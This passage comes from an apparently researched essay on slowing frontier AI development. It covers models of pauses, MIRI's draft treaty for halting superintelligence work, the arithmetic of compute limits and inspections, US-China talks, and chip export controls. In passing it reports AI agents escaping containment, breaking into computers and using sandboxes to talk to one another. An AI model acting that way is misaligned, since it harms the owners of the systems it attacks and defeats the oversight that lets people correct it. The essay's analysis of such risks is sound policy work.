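Gan calls the magnitudes judgements, not estimates. He inferred the fitted productivity from the AI Futures Project's guess that a ceiling would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which he treated as the effect of a year's pause. If the ceiling cut the risk only to 60%, the same method would give less than half the productivity. Reaching the same ceiling would then take about 32 months even with every chip in safety research, and the promise would fail.

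The 75% guess is far above most others. Gan mentions forecasters who put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. He finds that lower figures do not change the limits of 0.57 and 0.69, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. Someone who put the full-speed risk at 10% and kept the original ceiling would need only about six months of research at the fitted productivity.

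The model also leaves out the behaviour of companies and rivals. Gan assumes that companies obey the rule and that inspectors can measure the hazard, and he represents the rival only as a fixed limit of 12 months. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations, and says that he checked all of it. The main results are easy to reproduce by hand. The structure of the argument seems solid, but the percentages are illustrations. Meeting a strict ceiling requires a minimum amount of knowledge, which takes time to acquire, and a deadline limits that time.

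### Slowing down in order to learn

In Gan's model, the regulator already knows how dangerous the AI systems are and uses the delay to make them safer. Other economists model a regulator who does not know whether the technology is dangerous and slows it down to find out.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that a technology is either good or bad, and that nobody can reverse its expansion. People learn which it is partly by using more of it and partly by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear. The company may know more than the regulator. It may also care too little about harm to others, or stand to gain too much from success.

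Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge, given what it knows, then sets that as the maximum and updates it as evidence arrives. A company with worrying private information can go slower, and they prove that society never loses on average when it does. Under their assumptions, the regulator does at least as well as if it had controlled the technology itself, whatever the company knows or wants, and no other policy has a better worst case. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only such policy that the regulator would never later have reason to replace.

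That last result matters for a government whose promises companies might doubt. But "worst case" here refers to what the company might know or want, not to what the technology might do. A regulator with poor information will set a poor limit, and a catastrophe can still happen at the permitted speed. The regulator also needs to measure the "level" of a technology, which is hard for released models and harder for secret ones. The model includes only one company, so no competitor can overtake it. Koh and Sanguanmoo also allow for time to reduce the danger as well as reveal it, and find that a speed limit is still the best policy.

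Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reached a related conclusion about use in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They assume that a new technology speeds up growth across many industries but may cause a disaster, and that society learns about the risk over time. In their model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's productivity, a more promising technology can call for slower adoption, because society has more to lose. Companies adopt too quickly when others bear part of the damage, and a single rule for all industries generally does not fully correct this.

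This supports keeping AI out of some risky uses for a while, but it is a much weaker argument for slowing AI development, since a model can be dangerous inside the company that built it. The result also depends on people learning about AI while they wait. If they learn mainly by using it, they learn less by waiting, and the economist Joshua Gans has found that this generally favours faster adoption.

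### What the companies stopped in 2026

No government has tried any of the four options on a frontier developer. The closest evidence comes from companies' own decisions. In August, OpenAI paused a major training run over Astra's possible hacking abilities. It also paused some other training after the attack on Hugging Face. In September, it stopped training its latest models after its containment failed again.

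OpenAI used at least some of the time well, since it extended its monitoring and wrote its guidelines on safety cases. But nobody can estimate from this how productive a pause is. Engineers might have built the same monitoring without stopping, and monitoring contains a misbehaving model without removing its tendency to misbehave. The August decisions also caused little visible delay, since Astra was on sale by September.

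Anthropic kept training new models around the time of Amodei's essay, which is consistent with his statement that pacing does not mean halting training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. That may well be true, but checking it would require knowing what the company would otherwise have done.

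The companies could easily start their pauses because no rival had to agree, and they could end them just as easily. A legal pause would at least have a published rule for when it ends.

### Self-interest, unused chips and lost cures

The people calling for a slowdown run the companies that are ahead. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic has submitted draft papers for a share listing and that xAI has raised $20 billion to expand. A rule that froze everyone's progress would protect the leaders from competitors, and warnings about a product's power can also advertise it. Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording, so the letter was not purely a revolt by worried staff.

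This is a good reason to examine the details of any rule the companies propose, but not to assume that the danger is invented. The compute floors would limit a company's capability research to 5% of its chips, a large sacrifice for a leader whose position depends on research. Agreements between the companies alone deserve more suspicion, since competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back improvements. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. He still wants companies to begin setting standards together before laws are in place, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

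Another objection is that chip makers keep producing chips during a pause, so when it ends, companies can put several years' worth of new compute into research at once. The AI Futures Project takes this seriously for long international agreements but thinks it matters less for a domestic slowdown, which could last only about a year before a rival caught up. Using the chips to serve customers does not remove the problem, because a company can switch them back to research overnight. A pause therefore needs a rule for how it ends. Gan's learn-first plan includes such a rule, limiting research to an eighth of the company's compute when development resumes.

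The objection that delay causes harm is harder to answer. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI does speed up medicine, a year's delay will lead to deaths that could have been prevented. IFP replies that slowing the most dangerous research need not slow everything else. Companies could use the same chips to offer existing models to more people or to build tools for science, and capabilities could still improve much faster than they do today.

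That reply works for the compute floors, which reserve most chips for customers, but not for the learn-first plan, which cuts customers off. Even under the floors, a cure that needs a stronger model will arrive later. Gan does not convert lost services and the risk of catastrophe into a common measure, which is honest but leaves politicians to weigh them. Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75% should accept almost any of these delays, since a catastrophe would deprive everyone of AI's future benefits, including patients. If the risk is 1%, the case for delay depends much more on how many lives AI would save in the meantime and how much weight to give future generations.

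### Prospects in Congress

In November Amodei published an outline for a federal law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier. He still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. States could set stricter rules, and companies that complied with the federal law could still be sued for negligence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees with much of this but doubts that the risk assessments and audits would be effective, because a company that wanted to game them probably could.

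Amodei is asking Congress to pass three bills, according to thezvi, and all three are aimed at China. It is easier to win support for such bills than for a limit on American companies, and they might extend the time available for such a limit. President Trump has rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

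Even with Democrats in control of both houses of Congress from January 2027, Trump could veto a pacing law. Overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each house, and therefore many Republican votes. A binding limit on the pace of AI development looks unlikely before he leaves office in 2029 unless something changes his mind. Funding for testing and disclosure laws have better prospects, because members can vote for them without deciding whether AI should slow down. The AI Futures Project believes the government could impose some kinds of pacing without Congress, but this would require a president who supported it.

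Another serious incident could change this quickly. IFP fears that a frightened Congress would then adopt whatever measure was available, such as a ban on new data centres, which would slow useful applications of AI as well as dangerous research.

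## An international halt until safety can be shown

A country that slows down alone can do so only until a foreign rival catches up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that has warned about AI for more than twenty years, wants an agreement that would stop every country at once. Its researchers do not think safety tests or licences would be enough, because nobody, including a regulator, knows how to make a superintelligence safe. (By superintelligence they mean AI that is substantially smarter than people at every kind of mental work.)

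Many people outside MIRI share this aim. In October 2025 tens of thousands signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing such systems until most scientists agree that developers will build them safely and keep them under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. A month later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presented MIRI's draft of a treaty to enforce such a ban. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide limit on compute, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

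### What the draft would ban

The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, on which each would have a veto. Other countries could join and keep using AI chips under inspection, but countries that stayed out could not buy the chips. The rules for a new model depend on how many computing operations the developer uses to train it:

| Computing operations | Rule |
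|---|---|
| Under 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the training, which may use only methods on an approved list |
| Over 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and a hundredth of California's. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Companies could keep running models they had already trained, but could not use more than 10^23 operations to train any of them further.

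Governments would have 120 days to bring every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach the lower limit in the table and two years to reach the upper one. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners.

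The draft also bans research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training it across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. If a country breaks the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could eventually disable its data centres.

The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems, experts agree that the resulting methods would work on a superintelligence, and governments have strong controls on misuse. An internationally monitored project would then build the more capable systems. The whole process could take decades.

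### What a regulator needs to know

A regulator who licenses a model has to know whether it is safe, but one who enforces a halt only has to know whether someone is building it, which she can find out by counting chips. In this respect the draft resembles the Delaney clause. Officials could enforce that clause because they controlled the list of approved additives, whereas nobody has a complete list of the world's AI chips.

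Even a halt can't guarantee safety if inspectors miss a large enough cluster, or if someone can build a superintelligence with less training than the limit allows. Nobody knows how much training that would take. Scher and colleagues describe their limits as guesses and set them low to leave a margin.

A theory of safety would also be needed again when someone proposes to lift the halt. Both the draft and the Statement require a scientific consensus before that can happen, but neither specifies how many experts must agree. The experts might struggle to agree about systems that none of them had been allowed to build. Amodei made a similar objection to a pause in 2023, but it is weaker now because a halt today would still let experts study the models of 2026, including some that have attacked a company.

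### What inspectors can see

A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because it is large and draws a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect that fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. To enforce a limit of 16 H100s, governments would need sales records, police work and whistleblowers as well as satellites.

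New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML produces all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of those chips. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory, although China is building its own supply chain.

Inspectors could also learn how companies use their chips by checking the connections between them. With the methods of 2025, training a model required much faster connections than running a finished one, so a company with slow cables could serve customers but not train. This difference may not last. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) warns that engineers are learning to train over slow connections, which would let them spread the work across small sites and ordinary computers. It is unclear whether anyone can reliably detect such sites.

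Research is even harder to observe. The draft relies on interviews with AI researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside some organisations. These measures might detect a large project, since only about 5,000 researchers worked at the leading AI companies in 2025 and perhaps a few hundred of them were essential. But a handful of people with ordinary computers could look for a new approach to AI without attracting attention.

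The research ban has also become harder to enforce since MIRI published the draft. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could not obviously do much to advance AI research, so inspectors would not have to monitor what people asked the models to do. OpenAI estimates that its agents now do much of its shorter research work. Chips legally running an old model could therefore be used for banned research, and an inspector would have to read the model's work to find out. Scher and colleagues had given this as a reason to stop early.

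The draft also creates a problem by requiring the whole executive council to consent to a surprise inspection, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, avoids this by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Under MIRI's draft, each country would still have its own spies and satellites, and would no doubt draw conclusions from a veto, but it would have to act on suspicion instead of evidence.

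### How fast a fixed limit goes out of date

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If that compute falls by a factor of *f* each year, a compute limit has to fall by a factor of *f*^*n* over *n* years to keep covering the same models. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of 3 for *f*. The economist Robin Hanson estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over the last four years, with a range of 3 to 30. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, so his estimate does not directly measure the change in training compute, but 10 is within the range of 3 to 60 that *The Closing Window* (2026) gives for training.

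Over five years, the two rates lead to very different limits:

| | Factor of 3 a year | Factor of 10 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in the compute needed | 243 times | 100,000 times |
| New upper limit, in place of 10^24 operations | 4 × 10^21 | 10^19 |
| New limit on uninspected clusters, in place of 16 H100s | 7% of one H100 | 0.016% of one H100 |
| Time for 16 H100s to train a model as capable as today's limit allows | 3 days | 10 minutes |

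At the slower rate, the ban would have to cover training that the original draft doesn't require anyone to report. The new limit on uninspected clusters would be so low that a good gaming computer would exceed it, as would a phone at the faster rate.

Inspectors would have trouble finding training sites well before the five years were up. Suppose a dangerous model now takes 10,000 chips to train, about the smallest site intelligence agencies can probably find. If the number of chips needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, 100 chips could do the same work after 4.2 years. If it falls by a factor of 10, that would take two years.

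These calculations assume that research continues, and the draft bans it for this reason. If the ban slowed the yearly factor to 1.3, the limit would only have to fall by a factor of less than 4 over five years, and inspectors could probably cope. But progress can be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2. One secret discovery of that size would use up about two years of the margin, and inspectors might not know about it.

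### How long rivals would keep to a halt

Even perfect limits will not hold if one side expects to gain by breaking them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the model, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because it learns mostly by copying and has less to copy as it gets closer. If the follower secretly restarts, the leader has those 12 months to discover this and respond.

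The time a follower would need to catch up by cheating shrinks even while both countries obey the pause. Gan assumes that chip makers keep producing chips during the pause and that compute doubles every six months, so a country that cheats later has more chips. The follower could catch up in 8.6 months if it restarted a year into the pause, and in 5.7 months if it restarted after two years.

In Gan's main example, each country values the outcomes as follows:

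| Outcome | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both keep to the pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |

If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it restarts too, and both countries are back in a race. So if the chance of discovery is *q*, cheating is worth

3.2(1 − *q*) + 1.0*q* = 3.2 − 2.2*q*.

Cheating is no better than obeying, which yields 2.5, once *q*, the chance of being caught, reaches about 32%. Inspectors therefore need to catch only about 32% of cheats, but they have to do it within the time available. As that time shrinks, inspections have to become more intensive and so cost more, and there is a limit to what each country will pay. In the example, the required inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to either country once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into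 the pause.

Halving the cost of inspections extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it means that the agreement never starts. If the countries also agree to do equal amounts of safety research, and verify it, the limit moves from 18.9 to 25.5 months. If the two countries had equal compute, a follower still six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement would work at the original inspection cost. All of these limits fall well short of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's own plan for a US-China agreement, and further short of MIRI's decades.

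Gan chose the values in the table for illustration, and no evidence supports them, so the dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The mechanism is more convincing. In the model, a treaty moves closer to failing only while compute grows, which suggests limiting that growth. MIRI's draft allows the council to cap the number of AI chips made each year.

The model also shows that the threat of a race can fail to deter cheating if a race would be disastrous. When Gan replaces the illustrative risks with those of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused than answer cheating with a race, and the follower knows this, so the threat does not deter it. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then works only until month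 10.4. MIRI's researchers think a race would be even more dangerous than it is in this scenario, so they could hardly rely on a threat to restart one. That helps explain why their draft relies on a threat to the cheater's data centres instead.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about high risk. They model two companies that each choose how fast to go while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the leading company gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both companies' profits. If the danger is low, both race. At intermediate levels, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. If the danger is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and each slows down out of self-interest without a treaty. In Gan's game, by contrast, a country that breaks out alone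 can win strategic control, which may be worth a great deal of risk.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, much depends on whether the two governments believe the danger is high. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest capabilities for a while, as frontier developers already do, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

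### Hanson's objection

Hanson (2026) expects that any such halt would have to keep widening. As AI gets cheaper, more countries and companies can afford a system of any given power, so a treaty that starts with two governments and a few companies would soon have to cover many more. Its controls would start with specialised chips and move on to other computers. They might also extend beyond AI, because no clear line separates AI from other software, and regulators tend to expand their scope even when technology stands still. The world has so far given global bodies little more than the power to scold, so Hanson thinks a body able to enforce all this would in effect be a world government.

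Hanson also considers the word "pause" misleading. He argues that nobody is close to a breakthrough in controlling AI, so a halt that lasts until regulators stop worrying could last a very long time. He adds that people mostly learn to control things by practising on examples, and a halt would prevent them from building any. He accepts that a bad enough danger could justify even unreliable and damaging measures, so for him the case for a halt depends on how bad this danger is.

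The arithmetic in the previous section supports his first point. MIRI would reply that its ban on research is meant to stop AI from getting cheaper, so that the rest of the agreement would not have to keep growing. That is a fair answer if the ban works. But the ban is already very wide. It covers chip design and the teaching of prohibited methods, and its administrators could add other approaches to AI, such as systems modelled on the brain.

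A treaty can also regulate private business closely without creating a world government. International inspectors already monitor over 700 nuclear facilities, while national governments make and enforce the laws. Scher and colleagues would also leave most enforcement to national governments. Under their draft, however, the United States and China could change the limits for everyone, and a country that refused to join would lose access to AI chips. People in Brazil or Nigeria might not see much difference between that arrangement and a world government run by those two countries.

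Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They think the alternative is worse, because the first people to control a superintelligence might gain unrivalled power, and there could be fewer than ten of them. This reply depends on superintelligence being both possible and near, so it won't persuade someone who doubts either to accept the surveillance.

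A halt might reduce the danger even without a breakthrough. Companies in a hurry make careless mistakes, such as using sandboxes that let OpenAI's agents talk to one another, and engineers already know how to fix many of these. This is a good argument for pausing for a year or two, but not for decades.

### The record of the non-proliferation treaty

Supporters of a halt often point to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 1970 and now has 191 members. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are nine today. The treaty's critics reply that India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, that North Korea joined and then left, and that many other countries would have gone without such weapons anyway because they had American protection or could not afford them. Inspectors also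 missed a secret weapons programme that Iraq ran in the 1980s while it was a member, and they gained wider powers in 1997.

Nobody can observe how many nuclear powers there would have been without the treaty, so this dispute can't be settled conclusively. Still, most people would count slower proliferation as a success, even with four exceptions. MIRI cannot use that standard for its own agreement, under which four exceptions would be four failures. Scher and colleagues compare the creation of a single superintelligence by a country outside the agreement to a mass exchange of thermonuclear weapons, and write that nobody can be allowed to build one "even once".

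The comparison misleads in other ways too. The nuclear treaty let five countries keep their weapons, whereas a halt would ask the most from the two countries that are ahead in AI. Enriching uranium has also not become three times cheaper every year. In one respect a halt would be easier to enforce, because uranium can be mined in many places, while only one company sells the machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

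### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments that would have to lead a halt, have agreed to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI at a summit in September 2026, with its next meeting due by November. They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because Trump dislikes the term "AI", while the Chinese government calls them the AI Dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

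On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to use their next round of talks, in Shenzhen the following week, to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not expect the two countries' interests always to coincide. A week later, public statements still did not specify what would count as a serious incident, who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

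For even the alerts to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The United States has no federal law that does this, only the state laws, which have gaps. Triolo thinks a likely trigger for an alert would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

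*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue does not commit either country to slow AI development. The announcements before the Shenzhen meeting also did not include a limit on training, a register of chips or a right to inspect each other's data centres. MIRI's own plan would begin with modest steps to build confidence, and the dialogue could be one of them. But Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He said the United States is ahead and China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

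## Controls on who gets chips and models

While American and Chinese officials discuss how to warn each other about incidents, the United States is trying to keep China behind by limiting its access to advanced AI chips. In 2026 American companies and officials also began to restrict access to the best models, even within the United States. These controls affect who can use the technology first and how long others have to wait, but they don't make a model safer. The delay reduces the danger only if somebody uses the time well.

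### Chips for China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences, which it mostly refused, for sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip for the Chinese market with slower connections. The department extended the requirement to the H800 a year later, but DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. V3 was the basis of R1, which shook American stock markets in January 2025.

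The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited chip sales to much of the world, but the Trump administration never enforced it. In January 2026 it approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. The Chinese government then told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect China's own chip makers, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

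Restricting China's ability to make AI chips has probably mattered more than restricting its purchases of them. ASML has been unable to sell China its most advanced chipmaking machines since 2019, and since December 2024 American rules have barred sales to China of the very fast memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours estimates that America produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

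Some of those chips are smuggled in. An April 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a low estimate of 290,000 smuggled chips. One smuggling network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. At about $30,000 per chip, that is less than 2% of Epoch's low estimate.

Renting chips abroad is a bigger channel. American rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but did not stop those companies from renting the same chips in other countries. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. They carried their training data on hard drives in their suitcases, because sending it over the internet could have taken months, and planned to fly home with the finished model.

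On 15 November 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule against this practice, which BIS (2026) describes as a way to stop companies getting around existing limits. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with computing power above a threshold. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The servers usually hold eight chips each, so the engineers in Malaysia would have used about three times the threshold. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, and 750 chips would take about five months to provide that. A Chinese company could therefore still train a model like V3 below the threshold, but not a frontier model of 2026 in any useful time.

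The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American and the supplier reports the sale. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect to continue doing so. The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, so they have until about mid-February 2027.

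To enforce this, officials need to know who is actually using the chips, and customers can hide behind intermediaries. A company could also rent 700 chips at each of several sites. The rule counts sites together if they share work, but someone has to discover that they do. The rule may also fail in court, because Congress has not passed a law that brings rented computing power under the bureau's rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the bureau used to advise that such rentals were outside its rules and had asked Congress for a law to change that.

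The rule may already be having an effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu has postponed releases because it has less access to chips, and that data centres in the region have spare capacity. These reports came within weeks of the rule, before the 90 days were up, so data centres may have acted early, or the cause may be unrelated. An earlier case is more convincing. After Malaysia began requiring permits for AI chip exports, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, though some of that trade may have moved to other countries.

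### How far behind China is

On 3 December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk compiled the main estimates of how much Chinese AI depends on American AI. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. American companies' compute advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese companies recover about half of that by learning from American models.

The first figure comes from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index and compares when American and Chinese models reached the same level. Since 2023 the gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Small differences in score can change the estimated gap a lot. OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 in April 2025, and a Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 145.3 in July, with a margin of error of about plus or minus three points. China was three months behind if Qwen3 matched o3, but further behind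 if it fell just short, because DeepSeek's model of December 2025 still scored only 144.6.

These are public release dates. ChinaTalk adds about two months because American companies often hold back their best models for a while, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

"Months behind" can also mean two things, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Most published figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A government thinking about slowing down needs to know how long the follower would take to reach the leader's current position. In Gan's model of a pause, for instance, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up.

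IFP produced the other two figures. In ChinaTalk's account, it started from an estimate that the top American companies have 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, it calculated that this should give the American companies a 13-month lead. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. IFP then estimated that Chinese companies gain 6.5 months from distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. That is two doublings, the equivalent of giving them four times as many chips.

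The result depends heavily on how one counts chips. A Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of about 5 to 1. At 3.25 months per doubling, that ratio would produce a lead of just under eight months. This is close to the actual gap, so distillation would explain almost none of it. IFP's comparison is better for this purpose because it covers the companies that build frontier models instead of whole countries, but a twofold error in its ratio would change the expected lead by more than three months.

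It is also hard to measure what distillation achieves. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, Anthropic had counted over 180 million messages from five companies in five months. These figures don't measure how much the companies' own models improved. The best public evidence of that includes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But the small model started out weak, so it had far more to learn than a nearly leading model has.

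Some developers doubt that distillation matters so much. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that it mostly provides starting material, and that the big gains come later, from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Beren works at Zyphra, an American company that also distils. He thinks Chinese companies could pay experts to write similar data, but prefer distillation because it is much cheaper. If he is right, blocking distillation would raise their costs and delay them, but perhaps by less than 6.5 months.

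ChinaTalk leans the other way, because a follower has other advantages. It can buy the leaders' training tasks a few months later at a fraction of the price, read about methods that have already worked, or steal secrets. The founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. One reason, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, was that copying could keep closing the gap with the leaders but would make it hard to overtake them.

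### If American companies waited six months

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies may not gain any time on American ones if American companies keep developing models at the same speed but hold each one back six months longer before release. Chinese companies would also have to wait six months longer for models to learn from.

Here is the calculation, starting from a gap of seven months behind public American models and nine behind the companies' internal ones:

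| How much progress Chinese companies lose | Months behind internal American models | Months behind public American models |
|---|---|---|
| Six months (they depend fully on new releases) | 15 | 7 |
| Three months | 12 | 4 |
| None (they do not depend on releases) | 9 | 1 |

With the extra wait, the public models are eight months behind the internal ones, so each figure in the last column is eight less than the one before it. Chinese companies don't come any closer to the best American models in any row, but American companies could lose their market advantage, and with it some of the money that pays for chips.

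The top row is probably too optimistic. Ideas spread before products do, through conversations, theft and staff who change jobs. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough for others to reproduce it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

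There may also be less distillation left to prevent. Anthropic thinks its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of resellers in China, some of whom sell their customers' exchanges with Claude as training data. If the defences hold, Chinese companies will fall further behind even without a delay, so a government cannot count that gain as a benefit of delay.

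The coming year should partly test IFP's estimate of how much distillation matters. If the gap stays at seven months despite the defences, the estimate was too high. If the gap grows, it will be hard to tell how much of the growth is due to the defences and how much to the new chip rule.

Such a delay also does not slow development, because the company can still build on the unreleased model. A limit on compute would slow it, and the arithmetic above suggests that a company that gave up half its chips would lose about three months of its lead.

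### Does regulation give away the lead?

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". On this view, safety rules help China. (Sacks also pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's sales abroad, which is hard to reconcile with counting every month.)

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes it. He argues that dropping safety rules does not produce a lasting lead, because AI capabilities spread within months. It also does not reliably speed up innovation, since clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. He also argues that it harms national security, because every country ends up exposed to weapons and accidents that its own rules could have made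 less likely.

His main evidence for the first point is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Later results are less dramatic. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked third on one index in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the best American model has 65 points on the same index and the best Chinese one has 47. So China keeps reaching the level the United States had some months earlier, but it is still behind.

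Abiri's second point is his weakest when applied to frontier AI. He mentions environmental standards, which helped create demand for electric cars. A rule that keeps a model off the market for six months creates no similar demand, although it might create demand for better tests.

A sceptic could also use the first point against him by arguing that if capabilities spread within months, American rules can delay a dangerous capability only by months, because a Chinese company will soon publish it. This is a serious problem for rules about misuse. It matters less for dangers that start inside whichever companies are ahead, such as a model that breaks out of its tests.

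In 2023, Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* already argued that the United States was far enough ahead of China to regulate, partly because chip controls "all but guarantee" that China would lack the chips for the next generation of models. That forecast was wrong, as Chinese companies have trained several generations since then, partly on American chips, but the United States is still ahead.

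Some people in Washington want the US to widen its lead in AI before slowing down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian recounts asking people with this view how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Without a number, "get further ahead first" can justify postponing regulation forever. A government that sincerely plans to slow down later should state what lead it needs and how it will measure it, so that others can tell when it has reached that lead.

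### Who gets the best models first

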